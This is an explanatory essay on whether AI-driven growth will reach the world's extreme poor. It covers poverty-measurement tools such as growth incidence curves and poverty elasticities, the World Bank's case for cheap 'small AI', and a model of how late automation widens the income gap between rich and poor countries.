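# Will AI-driven growth reach the poorest? What the evidence on who gains from growth shows

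## Who the poorest are and how economists measure who gains from growth

Economic growth is a rise in what an economy produces, which economists usually state per person and per year. Many economists, along with development agencies and the heads of artificial intelligence (AI) companies, expect AI to speed up growth because software that takes over tasks, or helps people do them faster, lets the same workforce produce more. They disagree about who will receive the extra income, and most of all about whether it will reach the poorest.

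People disagree about whether AI-driven growth will reach the poorest partly because they mean different things by "reach". It can mean that the incomes of the poorest rise at all, or that they rise as fast as everyone else's, and either could take five years or fifty. Growth can raise the incomes of the poor but still leave them further behind, or raise them too late to help people who are old now. Economists who study poverty have long had tools for measuring these differences, and the basic ones need little more than a list of incomes before and after a period of growth.

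### The people below $3.00 a day

The World Bank, the international lender that compiles the standard global poverty figures, sets the extreme poverty line at $3.00 a day per person. This is in 2021 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries so that $3.00 buys roughly the same amount in Malawi as in Malaysia. The line is the median of the poorest countries' national poverty lines, which reflect what those countries consider the cost of basic needs. For a household of six, the typical size among the extreme poor, it equals $675 worth of goods a month in 2026 prices, according to the World Bank's *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed*.

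Some scholars think the line is too low to still be useful, and two recent proposals would add a second line ten or fifteen times higher. The Bank's economists reply that a $30 line would, at the margin, shift attention towards Slovakia and Hungary. The low line is better for a question about the world's poorest people, though a person can gain a good deal and still be below it.

In September 2026 the World Bank (2026) estimated that 824 million people, 10.1 per cent of humanity, lived in extreme poverty in 2024. Its *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) gives 811 million for 2026. Only the 2024 estimate rests on enough household surveys. For 2025 and 2026 the Bank updates older surveys using projections of national growth. The difference of 13 million is therefore weak evidence that extreme poverty is falling, especially since the Bank had lowered its 2024 estimate by 22.5 million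 since March, mainly because a new survey in South Asia replaced an extrapolation.

About 2.3 billion people were extremely poor in 1990, according to the World Bank's *Poverty* page, and most of the decline since then has been in China and India. China had a billion extremely poor people in 1990 and almost none by 2015, according to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*. The global rate has hardly moved since 2019.

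The extreme poor live in different places than they did in 1990. In 2023 seven in ten lived in Sub-Saharan Africa, up from four in ten a decade earlier, according to the World Bank's *How has the profile of extreme poverty changed over the last decade?*. Nearly three-quarters lived in the countryside, and 53 per cent lived in rural Africa, which had a tenth of the world's population. Children under 15 made up 46 per cent. Low-income countries had 44 per cent of the extreme poor, up from 23 per cent in 2013, but only 9 per cent of the world's people. The World Bank expects that by 2030, 87 per cent of the extreme poor will live either in Sub-Saharan Africa or in places that suffer from conflict or weak government, or both.

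Most poor adults already work, and the World Bank puts their employment rate only 6 percentage points below that of other adults. The two groups differ in the kind of work they do and what it pays. *Jobs for the next generation*, a World Bank presentation (Gill, 2026), reported that 62 per cent of extremely poor workers are in agriculture, 18 per cent in industry and 21 per cent in services. Among workers living on more than $8.30 a day, 9 per cent are in agriculture and 63 per cent in services. Seven in ten extremely poor workers are self-employed or work in a household business and draw no wage, compared with about a quarter of the better-off group.

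An AI tool that speeds up office work directly affects few of these people. They would have to gain through better harvests, better prices for what they sell, cheaper goods, new jobs nearby or government transfers. Earnings matter more here than the number of jobs. The Bank calculates that raising the earnings of poor workers towards those of comparable non-poor workers could cut extreme poverty by nearly half, while raising employment in poor households to 75 per cent of working-age adults would cut it by a fifth.

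### From frontier economies to a poor household

Income from AI starts chiefly in the United States and China, the main frontier economies, which develop and first use the most advanced technology. For their growth to reach the poorest people, such as farmers in rural Africa, it has to spread to poorer countries and then reach the poorest within them.

For growth in the technologically leading countries to reach the world's poorest people, it first has to raise average income in poor countries. This may happen because rich customers buy more of what poor countries export, because investment, remittances or aid increase, or because people in poor countries adopt the technology themselves. The higher average then has to show up in the incomes of people at the bottom. Either step can fail while the other succeeds. The World Bank's *Five facts* reports that growth in Sub-Saharan Africa over the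 past decade was too low to make up for fast population growth, so the shortfall there began with average income. In China in the 1990s, average income grew rapidly, but the poorest people gained much less than the average.

Cord, Lopez and Page (2003) point out in *When I Use a Word…* that where mean income is below the poverty line, dividing income equally would leave everybody poor. In the very poorest places, redistribution therefore cannot substitute for raising average income.

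Losses at the two steps compound. Suppose 1 per cent of extra growth in the frontier economies adds 0.5 per cent to average income in a poor country, and poor people's incomes there grow at four-tenths of the average rate. Their incomes then rise by 0.2 per cent. These fractions are invented, but a small fraction at either step is enough to make the final gain small.

### The growth incidence curve

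To see what happens within a country, economists line up its people from poorest to richest and compare the line before and after a spell of growth. Ravallion and Chen (2001), in *Measuring pro-poor growth*, gave this comparison its standard form, the growth incidence curve. Write y0(p) for income at percentile p at the start, and y1(p) for income at the same percentile at the end. The curve plots

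g(p) = y1(p) / y0(p) − 1

for every percentile from the bottom to the top. Its height at the tenth percentile, for instance, is the growth in the income of whoever stands a tenth of the way up the line. If the curve lies above zero throughout, income rose at every rank. If it slopes upward, richer ranks grew faster and inequality increased; if it slopes downward, poorer ranks grew faster. A downward slope together with positive average growth is an unambiguous gain in social welfare, but it is not the most common shape, according to *On the social welfare interpretation of growth incidence curves*.

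The curve has a simple relation to average growth. It runs through the Lorenz curve, L(p), which gives the share of all income that goes to the poorest fraction p of the population. The slope of the Lorenz curve at a percentile, L′(p), is income at that percentile as a multiple of the mean. Income at a percentile is therefore that slope times mean income, μ, or y(p) = L′(p)μ, as Ravallion (2022), in *Growth Elasticities of Poverty Reduction*, writes it. Put this into the definition above, with γ for the growth rate of the mean, and the result is

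g(p) = (1 + γ) × L1′(p) / L0′(p) − 1.

Growth at each rank thus depends on how much the whole economy grew and on whether income at that rank rose or fell relative to the mean. When relative incomes don't change, the ratio of slopes is 1 and the curve is a flat line at height γ.

To get a single number for the poor, Ravallion and Chen average the curve over the percentiles that were below the poverty line at the start. If H0 is the share of the population that was poor then,

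rate of pro-poor growth = (1/H0) × ∫ g(p) dp, taken from p = 0 to p = H0.

The words "at the start" do a lot of work in this definition. Imagine two poor people on $1 and $2 a day, of whom only the second gains, moving to $3.10. The average income of people below the line falls from $1.50 to $1, because the person who gained no longer counts as poor, although nobody has lost a cent. The rate of pro-poor growth is 27.5 per cent, the average of 0 and 55. It also agrees with an established measure of poverty, the Watts index, which takes the logarithm of the poverty line divided by each poor person's income and averages it over the population, counting everyone else as zero. In the journal version, *Measuring pro-poor growth* (2003), Ravallion and Chen equate their rate with the rate of change in the Watts index divided by the share of people who are poor. (The index falls as poor people's incomes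 rise, so the sign flips.)

The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, from November 2026, reports that average consumption worldwide rose by about 70 per cent between 1990 and 2026, from $13 to $22 a day, while average consumption among people in extreme poverty rose by about 10 per cent, from $1.80 to $1.95. The Bank's economists are careful to write of those "remaining" in extreme poverty. The average for people below a fixed line of $3.00 a day can never exceed $3.00, and it excludes everyone who has crossed the line. The figures therefore show how poor today's extreme poor are, but not what growth did for the people who were poor in 1990, many of whom were Chinese or Indian and are no longer poor.

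Ravallion and Chen applied their tools to household surveys from China. Between 1990 and 1999, mean income per person grew by 7 per cent a year. It grew by 3 per cent a year at the poorest percentile and 11 per cent at the richest, and the rate of pro-poor growth was around 4 per cent. Over nine years, growth of 3 per cent a year adds about 30 per cent to an income, while 11 per cent a year adds more than 150 per cent. For a few years in the middle of the decade this pattern reversed, and the rate of pro-poor growth rose to 10 per cent a year while the mean grew by 8 per cent.

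### A worked example

In a hypothetical country, five people live on $1, $2, $4, $8 and $25 a day. After the economy grows, they live on $1.10, $2.20, $4.60, $10 and $32.10. Mean income has risen 25 per cent, from $8 to $10.

| Person | Before | After | Growth, g(p) | Gain | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | $1.00 | $1.10 | 10% | $0.10 | 1% |
| Second | $2.00 | $2.20 | 10% | $0.20 | 2% |
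| Third | $4.00 | $4.60 | 15% | $0.60 | 6% |
| Fourth | $8.00 | $10.00 | 25% | $2.00 | 20% |
| Richest | $25.00 | $32.10 | 28.4% | $7.10 | 71% |

The Lorenz formula gives the same growth rates. The poorest person had 0.125 of the mean before growth and 0.11 afterwards, a ratio of 0.88. Multiplying this by the mean's growth factor of 1.25 gives 1.10, or growth of 10 per cent for the poorest person.

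Two people are below $3.00 at the start, so the rate of pro-poor growth is 10 per cent. The poor gained from growth even though the poverty rate stayed at 40 per cent. Averaged over the whole population, their shortfall from the line shrank from 20 to 18 per cent of the line, a gain that the poverty rate alone does not show.

Economists call growth absolutely pro-poor if the incomes of the poor rise, as they did here. They call it relatively pro-poor if those incomes rise faster than the average. Here they rose more slowly, so the two poor people's share of all income fell from 7.5 to 6.6 per cent. The two make up two-fifths of the population but received 3 per cent of the gain in dollars, and the gap between the poorest and the richest person widened from $24 a day to $31.

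The country's 25 per cent growth rate is the growth in mean income, which weights each person's growth rate by their starting income. The richest person started with 25 of the 40 dollars and so gets 62.5 per cent of the weight, while the poorest gets 2.5 per cent. Weighting all five people equally gives an average growth rate of 17.7 per cent.

If the growth rates in the example repeated every period, the second person would pass $3.00 in the fifth period and the poorest in the twelfth. If everyone's income grew at the average rate of 25 per cent instead, the second person would pass it in the second period and the poorest in the fifth.

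### Which verdict should count

Cord and colleagues point out that the relative standard favours an economy that grows by 2 per cent while the incomes of its poor grow by 3 per cent over one that grows by 6 per cent while the incomes of its poor grow by 4 per cent, even though the incomes of the poor grow faster in the second. The absolute standard is too lenient, because any gain to the poor meets it, however small. Cord and colleagues adopted the absolute standard as a working definition, but added that the gains of the poor should still be compared with average growth and with the past.

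In 2004, Nanak Kakwani and Ravallion disagreed over how to define pro-poor growth, with China as the test case. Kakwani, then director of a United Nations research centre on poverty, held that growth is pro-poor only if the poor gain at a higher rate than the non-poor. By that definition, China's growth was biased against the poor. Ravallion replied in the International Poverty Centre's *Defining pro-poor growth* (2004) that the share of Chinese people living on less than $1 a day, the poverty line at the time, had fallen from 64 per cent around 1980 to 17 per cent in 2001. He found it hard to accept a definition that excluded "possibly the most successful sustained record against poverty in recorded history". He added that poverty would have fallen even faster if inequality had not risen so steeply.

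People's idea of poverty also changes as a country grows richer. China's official rural poverty rate fell only from about 24 per cent around 1985 to 16 per cent in 2011, even though mean rural income rose sixfold. Ravallion attributes this mainly to the government more than doubling the real value of its poverty line over that period. Both approaches are valid, but judging poverty by a society's current standards will show less progress than using a fixed line.

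The dollar comparison is the strictest, and almost no growth satisfies it. If every income in the five-person country had risen by 25 per cent, the poorest person would have gained 25 cents and the richest $6.25. The comparison is useful for judging who can outbid whom for land, housing or schooling, but it is too strict a test of whether growth helped the poor.

Discussions of AI need both the absolute and relative senses, because optimists and pessimists are often talking about different ones. AI could raise the incomes of poor farmers and still widen the gap between them and everyone else.

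### The growth elasticity of poverty

Forecasters can quickly estimate how growth will change poverty by using the growth elasticity of poverty, which is the percentage change in the poverty rate that goes with one per cent growth in average income. For poor countries, Ravallion puts it at around −2 on average, and typically between −4 and −1, if all incomes grow at the same rate. At an elasticity of −2, growth of 5 per cent lowers the poverty rate by 10 per cent, not 10 percentage points, so a rate of 40 per cent would fall to 36 per cent.

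The elasticity of the poverty rate depends on how many people live just under the poverty line. It equals −z f(z)/H, where z is the poverty line, f(z) is the density of people at that line and H is the share of people who are poor. Modest growth lifts many people out of poverty if most of the poor live a little below $3.00 a day, but hardly anyone if most are near destitution. The five-person country is an extreme case because nobody in it has an income between $2 and $4. Its poverty rate would not have changed even if every income had grown by 25 per cent. Elasticities also differ between real countries, though less starkly. Using the older line of $1.90 a day, Ravallion calculated elasticities of −3.2 for India and −1.6 for Nigeria.

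How much growth reduces poverty also depends heavily on how unequal a country is to begin with. Cord and colleagues calculated elasticities for a hypothetical country whose poverty line is about a third of its average income, assuming that the logarithm of income follows a bell curve. They varied the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all of it). The elasticity was −3.9 at a Gini of 0.3 and −0.8 at 0.6. One per cent of growth would therefore reduce the poverty rate almost five times as much in the more equal country, even if inequality stayed the same in both.

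Multiplying a single elasticity by a forecast of AI growth is therefore a poor way to predict what will happen in a particular place. Ravallion warns against treating the elasticity as constant even for one country, because it changes as incomes and inequality change. He also notes that every standard measure of poverty can improve while the very poorest are no better off. To check for this, he estimates a "floor", a weighted average of the lowest consumption levels that gives the poorest households the most weight. He finds that for the developing world as a whole, the floor has risen only very modestly with growth and is still barely above what a person needs to survive.

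### Limits of the curve and of the surveys behind it

A growth incidence curve compares income ranks, and different people may hold the same rank at different times. Suppose the two poor people in the worked example had changed places, so that the one on $1 rose to $2.20 and the one on $2 fell to $1.10. The curve would still show growth of 10 per cent for both ranks, even though one person's income had more than doubled and the other's had fallen by 45 per cent. Lo Bue and Palmisano (2020) make this objection in *The Individual Poverty Incidence of Growth* and instead use curves that follow the same individuals, which require repeated surveys of the same households.

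The choice of curve can reverse the result. In the United States over the past 50 years, curves by rank typically slope upward, while curves that follow people from their starting position are flat or slope downward, according to *Evaluating the Distributive Incidence of Growth Using Cross‐sections and Panels*. Much of that difference is built in, because people who start at the bottom can only move up. In Indonesia, Lo Bue and Palmisano found that growth between 1993 and 2000 brought the largest exits from poverty for people who had started out poorer, and that growth in the next two periods, up to 2014, helped them less. When they looked instead at people who were poor at the end of each period, the most recent period did no worse than the first. The rank-based curve can show whether a country has fewer destitute people than before, but not whether the families who were poor when a technology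 arrived gained from it.

Surveys also cover only a sample of people, so an apparent gain can be noise. *Asymptotic Distribution and Simultaneous Confidence Bands for Ratios of Quantile Functions* (2017) examines Uganda's growth incidence curve for 2002 to 2005. Growth in those years looked pro-poor with the narrow error bands from a World Bank software toolkit, but the reduction in poverty was not statistically significant when the bands were wide enough to cover the whole curve at once.

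Rich people tend to understate their incomes in surveys or refuse to take part, so surveys understate both average income and inequality. If the richest person in the example had refused, the survey would show mean growth of 19 per cent instead of 25, and the poor would appear to have received 10 per cent of the gain instead of 3. The poor's own income growth of 10 per cent would still be recorded correctly. The error therefore makes growth look better for the poor by the relative standard but does not affect the absolute one. It would matter more than usual if much of the income from AI went to the owners of models, chips and data centres, who are the kind of people surveys miss. Surveys also usually assign each member of a household an equal share of the household's income, so a wife or child who gets less can be poor without being counted.

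Finally, incomes measured in surveys often grow more slowly than the national accounts, the official statistics used to calculate gross domestic product (GDP). Ravallion takes 0.75 as a reasonable average for the ratio between the two growth rates, so when GDP per person grows by 4 per cent, mean income or consumption in surveys grows by about 3 per cent. Across the countries he examined, the poverty rate fell by 2.2 per cent for each 1 per cent of growth measured in surveys, but by 1.7 per cent for each 1 per cent of growth in GDP. Forecasts of what AI will add to growth are usually forecasts of GDP, so the 1.7 figure is the right one to use with them. Nobody knows exactly what explains the gap between surveys and national accounts. Part of it is probably income that rich households don't report, and the rest comes from errors in both sets of statistics and differences in what they count.

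## The case that AI will reach the poorest quickly

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, published in August 2026, is the fullest statement of the hopeful view. Its main claim is that AI could do for poor countries in a decade what might otherwise take a century. In the press release announcing the report, the Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, said AI had thrown developing economies "a lifeline". Poor countries could make these gains quickly and still not keep pace with rich ones. If adoption continues on current trends, the Bank expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies.

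### A shortage of expertise

Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 doctors for every 10,000 people in 2019, while the world average was 16.7. Primary schools in low-income countries have about 40 pupils per teacher, compared with about 15 in rich countries. Many farmers never see an agronomist, or even one of the extension officers governments employ to advise them. More money would not fix these shortages soon. Training a doctor takes almost a decade, so a government that expands its professional workforce today will wait a generation for the full result.

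Older software could not fill the gap because it followed explicit rules, and nobody can write rules that cover every blurred photograph of a sick leaf. AI models learn patterns from examples and can make a fair guess from incomplete information, as an experienced adviser does. The Bank's economists expect this to ease shortages of expertise, because where AI takes over the hardest part of a job, people with less training could do the rest. For example, a junior extension officer with an AI adviser could identify pests and interpret soil readings, which used to take a trained agronomist, and a policy analyst with AI simulation tools might work as a town planner.

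This argument draws on an idea from development economics, that an economy's weakest links hold back its output. A country short of skilled workers gains most from something that does skilled work, just as a country short of electricity gains most from a new source of power. By this reasoning, cheap AI is worth more in Malawi than in Germany, because Malawi is shorter of skilled workers.

The argument works only if a lack of expertise is the main constraint. In *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, Daniel Björkegren, a Columbia University economist who sat on the report's academic advisory committee, doubts that this is true of farming. He argues that even millions of data scientists working for smallholders would probably achieve little, because other things hold agriculture back. A farmer who learns which fertiliser to use still has to pay for it. The Bank's argument is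 stronger for health care, because in a clinic without a doctor the missing diagnosis is a large part of the problem, though a diagnosed patient still needs medicine.

### Voice calls and basic phones

The World Bank uses the term "small AI" for tools that work where power, internet access and devices are scarce. Some of these tools use a small model that can run on a phone or laptop without a connection. A model with up to 10 billion parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, needs 2 to 20 gigabytes of memory. Nuru, an app that diagnoses crop disease from a photograph of a leaf, runs offline like this. Other tools use a large model in a distant data centre, which people can reach from a simple device. People who call Ask Viamo Anything dial a local number on a basic phone, ask a question aloud and hear the answer, so they don't need a smartphone or the ability to read.

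Such tools have become much cheaper to run. In 2022 the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters, and by 2024 the smallest had 3.8 billion. Over the same period, the price of processing a million tokens (words or pieces of words) with a model this capable fell from about $20 to 7 cents.

Poor countries also don't have to pay to develop the most advanced models. Five American companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which is more than Argentina's GDP. Several developers let anyone download and modify their models. In Kenya, a service called PROMPTS answers questions from new and expectant mothers using a Swahili model adapted from one that Meta released. The World Bank advises most countries to start with existing tools, put their main effort into adapting them, and leave building the most advanced models for later,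 if they do it at all.

AI may also reduce the skill needed to use other technologies. People can now ask a computer questions in ordinary speech, and coding assistants can turn an everyday description into working software. One of the Bank's examples is a small shop whose till records every sale. An owner without the time or training to analyse the records gets little from them, but an AI tool could use them to spot trends and manage stock. If AI can do this widely, it would remove one reason why computers brought smaller gains in poor countries.

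### How many jobs AI could replace or assist

Gill argues that poorer countries have less to fear from AI because so few of their workers do the kind of work it can take over. The World Bank gives these shares of existing jobs, from which the last column follows by subtraction:

| | Open to automation | Open to augmentation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low- and middle-income countries | 4.5% | 16.2% | 79.3% |
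| High-income countries | 14.2% | 18.7% | 67.1% |

For every job in developing countries that AI could automate by doing tasks in a worker's place, there are 3.6 that it could augment by making the worker more productive. In rich countries the ratio is 1.3 to one.

The figures are based on an index by the International Labour Organization and NASK, a Polish research institute. Researchers score how far generative AI could perform each task in an occupation, combine the scores into a rating for the occupation, and sort occupations into bands. The Bank treats jobs with high exposure as more likely to be automated and jobs with medium exposure as more likely to be augmented. Each country's figures then depend on how many people work in each band. Poor countries have a low automation share because they have few clerks and many farmers, traders and labourers.

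Estimates of exposure depend heavily on the cut-off researchers choose. The Bank's cut-off counts about a quarter of all occupations as exposed, while other economists draw the line at the median occupation and find much larger shares. Gill's foreword puts the automation share at under a tenth in developing economies and over a third in high-income ones. The levels are therefore uncertain, but on either set of numbers the share at risk is at least three times as large in rich countries.

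The ratings describe what is technically possible, so a clerk with no computer counts as exposed. They also leave out new tasks that AI might create, which could make the augmentation share too low.

These percentages are less informative about the poorest people than they seem. "Low- and middle-income" covers countries as different as Burundi and Brazil, and most extremely poor workers are in agriculture, which falls largely in the "neither" column. A maize farmer counts as unexposed even if advice by phone would double the harvest. The figures support the claim that AI will not directly take poor farmers' work. Its effect on their incomes depends on the advice and public services that reach them, which the exposure index does not measure.

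### The technologists' version

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, went much further in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He described a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20 per cent a year. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help, and half from the spread of technologies that AI had helped to invent, including medicines. Amodei noted that some East Asian economies had sustained growth of about 10 per cent a year with human planners, and thought AI advisers to finance ministries and central banks might match or beat that.

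Growth of 20 per cent a year multiplies income about sixfold in ten years. Amodei estimated that such growth could bring Sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person within five to ten years. Someone living on $1.95 a day, the average among the extreme poor, would pass $3.00 in the third year if their income grew at that rate.

Amodei was less confident that AI could fix poverty than that it could invent new technologies, because economies depend on human choices and institutions that intelligence cannot simply work around. He named corruption as one obstacle and said the scenario would not happen by default. His timetable starts only once AI surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields.

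Since then, leaders of AI companies have kept their high growth estimates and said more about who might miss out. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeated that sustained growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year may be possible, but asked what such an economy would offer most people. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (February 2025) that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. He thought falling prices might be enough to spread the benefits, but was open to giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", an allowance of AI use.

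These are hopes from people who sell AI, and the developing world as a whole has never grown at anything close to 20 per cent. The World Bank's case does not depend on such growth, because a phone service that saves a farmer's crop is worth having even at ordinary growth rates.

### Less resistance, and fewer people to help

Managers, professionals and technicians make up fewer than 10 per cent of workers in low- and middle-income countries, against 41 per cent in rich ones. Björkegren suggests that this could speed up AI adoption, because AI threatens fewer people's jobs there and faces fewer rules written to protect them. A bill in New York state, for instance, would stop chatbots from giving advice that normally comes from licensed professionals. Kenya has two doctors for every 10,000 people, compared with 37 in the United States, and 90 per cent of Kenyans settle disputes outside the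 formal courts, so an AI adviser there would often have no professional to compete with. In countries with weak malpractice rules, however, patients have little remedy when a medical chatbot is wrong.

Poor countries have far fewer professionals than rich ones, which is also a handicap if AI mainly helps professionals. Firms in rich countries are adding AI to the work of people they already employ, so Björkegren expects AI that assists knowledge workers to favour those countries. Fully automating knowledge work might do more for the less educated, because a shopkeeper could then ask for a whole marketing strategy instead of help with a spreadsheet.

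This is in tension with the case made by the Bank, which is reassured that AI will augment a lot of work and automate little. The two can be reconciled for services that barely exist, since automating agronomists' work puts nobody out of a job where there are no agronomists. But Björkegren thinks even automated systems will need experts to oversee them, and that only wealthier developing countries such as Brazil and India may have enough of them.

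### What has to be true

Gill's promise depends on governments closing gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions, and those gaps are widest where the poorest live. In low-income countries, less than half the population has electricity and only about a quarter has internet access, according to the World Bank. Of the 3.4 billion people worldwide without mobile internet, about 3.1 billion live within range of a signal, so most are offline because of cost or other barriers rather than a lack of coverage. In rural Sub-Saharan Africa, about a third of schools have no regular electricity, and across the region 89 per cent of ten-year-olds cannot read a simple text.

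Institutions matter because they often explain the other shortages. In many developing countries, the state electricity company must sell to rural households below the market price, and the government is late to reimburse it for the difference. The company then loses money on each extra unit it sells, so it rations supply. Low-income countries have also done little planning for AI. By mid-2026, Rwanda was the only one of 25 to have published a national AI strategy.

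Small AI is meant to get around these obstacles, and it can for simple advice. But the Bank's economists acknowledge that designing tools around existing conditions limits what the tools can achieve, and that improving those conditions takes decades even when things go well. That is hard to reconcile with a promise to do a century's work in ten years. The promise is most believable for services that need only a basic phone, and least believable for anything that needs reliable power or good schools.

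A tool for very poor people may also never recover its costs, however cheap it is to run, because its users cannot afford to pay what it is worth to them. Governments or donors would then have to fund the service for years.

The Bank's view would be weakened if large trials found that farmers learned more from AI advisers but earned no more, since that would mean a lack of expertise was not the main limit on their incomes. It would also be weakened if phone services worked in trials but few of the rural poor used them, or if the gains went mainly to people who were already doing well. A broader test would compare household surveys from places where such services spread early with surveys from similar places where they spread late. If the poorest households' incomes grew no faster in the early places after five or ten years, AI would have failed to reach the poorest quickly, regardless of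 its effect on average income. Amodei's scenario is harder to refute because his timeline starts only once AI reaches a certain level, and a few slow years would prove little until AI had clearly passed it. Ten years of ordinary growth in Sub-Saharan Africa after that point would refute the scenario.

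## The case that poor countries will gain late and fall behind

AI could make every country richer and still widen the gap between them, so that poor countries gain in absolute terms but fall further behind rich ones. Several economists and international agencies expect this because poor countries would start using AI years after rich countries, and rich countries would keep growing in the meantime. They disagree about how wide the gap will become and how long it will last.

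### Who expects a wider gap

The United Nations Development Programme gave the broadest warning in *The Next Great Divergence*, published in December 2025. The title compares AI with the industrial revolution, when many Western countries modernised quickly and others fell behind. Philip Schellekens, the agency's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, told reporters that AI was "heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries" after 50 years of convergence (Khaleej Times, *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns*, 2025).

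In *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), UNDP warned of wider gaps in income, in people's capabilities and in how well governments work. It expects AI to help latecomers catch up if governments invest in electricity, connectivity and skills. Fortune reported from the launch that, within Asia, UNDP considers South Korea and Singapore well placed and Afghanistan and Myanmar badly placed. Schellekens (2025), in slides also titled *The Next Great Divergence*, cautioned that all such forecasts could be wrong, noting that Thomas Edison expected films to replace books.

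Kristalina Georgieva, managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said in October 2026 that the present investment boom was benefiting China, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and other countries with strong technology sectors, but bypassing most others. It was also raising demand for energy, which pushed up the prices of fuel, fertiliser and food, according to Fortune's *IMF chief slams' cowardice to make 'tough political choices' on AI* (2026). A farmer who buys fertiliser could therefore lose from AI before gaining anything.

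AI is only part of the divergence Georgieva described. The economies whose growth forecasts the IMF cut sharply were suffering from conflict and persistent inflation, according to Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026). Xinhua's *Risk of falling behind on AI most profound in developing economies* (2026) reports that Georgieva told journalists in August that a country's fortunes depended on its exposure to energy shocks and its economic weaknesses as well as its place in the AI supply chain.

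In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026) suggested that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade. She noted that advanced economies were three times better equipped with digital infrastructure than low-income countries.

Rafael Latham-Proença, who makes grants to speed up growth in poor countries at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, considers a much larger acceleration. In the funder's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), he asks what happens to everyone else if AI and robots come to do nearly all work in the frontier economies. He counts China as part of the frontier but India, one of Georgieva's winners, as a follower. Of these warnings, only his includes a formula for the size of the gap.

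### Four reasons for delay

People in poor countries can already download the latest chatbots, but Latham-Proença argues that using AI to produce goods and services will take longer there, for four reasons.

Poor countries have less of the work that AI does best. AI is much better at cognitive tasks than physical ones, and a large part of American output comes from industries such as banking, law and software, while Mali relies more on farming and mining. Automation raises output by taking over work, so an economy with little work of that kind gets a smaller boost, though Gill finds the difference reassuring.

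Automating physical work takes expensive machines, such as crop-spraying drones, driverless lorries and humanoid robots. Poor countries have less money to buy them and pay higher interest when they borrow. Latham-Proença expects an AI boom to make borrowing even harder, because capital would flow from poor countries to fast-growing rich ones. Software can also be expensive. One person can use a chatbot for free, but a firm that runs AI all day pays for every word it processes.

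Employers gain less from replacing workers with machines where wages are low. In Latham-Proença's example, a robot that does one worker's job costs $50,000 a year to own and run. A worker in Seattle costs $65,000 a year, so an employer there saves $15,000 a year by switching to the robot. A worker in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, costs $2,000 a year, so an employer there would spend an extra $48,000 a year by switching.

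Finally, to benefit from AI, firms need steady electricity, internet connections, data from sensors, and managers who can reorganise the work. Poor countries lack many of these complements. China's car factories are already full of robots, so manufacturers there can add AI-powered ones to existing production lines, while Zambia has no car factories and would have to build one first.

These obstacles apply more to machines than to advice. A farmer can ask a phone service about a diseased plant without needing a robot or a bank loan. So the World Bank could be right that AI advice will spread quickly, and Latham-Proença could be right that automated production will not. However, most output in the poorest countries comes from physical work, which advice can improve but not replace.

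### A model of late automation

Latham-Proença treats an economy as a long list of tasks, such as driving a lorry or filing a tax return, that either people or machines perform. Write f for the share of tasks that machines perform, K for the stock of machines and L for the number of workers. Output is

Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1 − f))^(1 − f).

The K machines are spread evenly over a share f of the tasks, so each of those tasks gets K/f, and the workers are spread evenly over the rest. Doing more of one task cannot make up for skipping another. A country can add machines faster than it can add workers, so the tasks that still need people hold back growth, though less as f rises. Once machines do every task, output can grow as fast as machines can produce more machines.

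*Catch-up growth after AI*, the technical note to Latham-Proença's essay (2026), assumes that full automation raises frontier growth from 2 per cent a year to 18 per cent. The higher figure comes from a simulation by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and Latham-Proença presents it as a published benchmark, not as his forecast. In the simulated economy, each dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, people invest 56 per cent of that output, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year. The stock of machines therefore grows by 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.18, or 18 per cent a year. If people invested only a quarter of output and machines wore out at 5 per cent a year, each dollar's worth of machines would have to produce 92 cents a year to give the same growth.

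He assumes that f follows an S-curve. Automation starts slowly, speeds up as machines improve, and slows again when only the hardest tasks remain. In his central case the transition takes 15 years, with a few years for research and software and then roughly a decade for power, factories, regulation and reorganisation. Partial automation adds much less to growth. Growth reaches 7.7 per cent if machines take over half of the tasks that people do now, and 12.1 per cent if they take over three-quarters.

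A poor country follows the same curve D years later. If f_F is the share in the frontier economy and f_P the share in the poor one, then

f_P(t) = f_F(t − D).

Latham-Proença sets D at ten years. Poor countries got recent digital technologies six to eight years after rich ones, and Latham-Proença adds a few years to account for slower and lighter use.

### What the delay costs

To isolate the cost of delay, Latham-Proença compares two versions of the same poor country, one that automates along with the frontier and one that starts D years later. Let b(t) be the growth that AI adds in year t of the transition. Ordinary growth is the same in both versions and cancels out. By year t, the early version has had all of the boost up to t, and the late version has had only the part up to t − D. The difference between the logarithms of their incomes is therefore the boost from the last D years of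 the early version's path:

ln(y_early / y_late) = ∫ b(s) ds, taken from s = t − D to s = t.

Once both versions have finished the transition, the boost has been at its final level for the whole of that stretch. Call that level B, the new growth rate minus the old one. The integral is then D × B, and

y_early / y_late = exp(D × B).

The ratio does not depend on the shape of the curve, because the late version has had D more years at the old growth rate and D fewer at the new one. With a delay of ten years and growth rising from 2 to 18 per cent, the ratio is exp(10 × 0.16), or 4.95. If growth rises only to 4.5 per cent, the ratio is exp(10 × 0.025), or 1.28.

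The table shows how many times higher income would be with immediate adoption than with late adoption, if growth starts at 2 per cent. The top row uses Georgieva's figure of half a percentage point.

| Growth after the transition | 5-year delay | 10-year delay | 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 4.5% | 1.13 | 1.28 | 1.65 |
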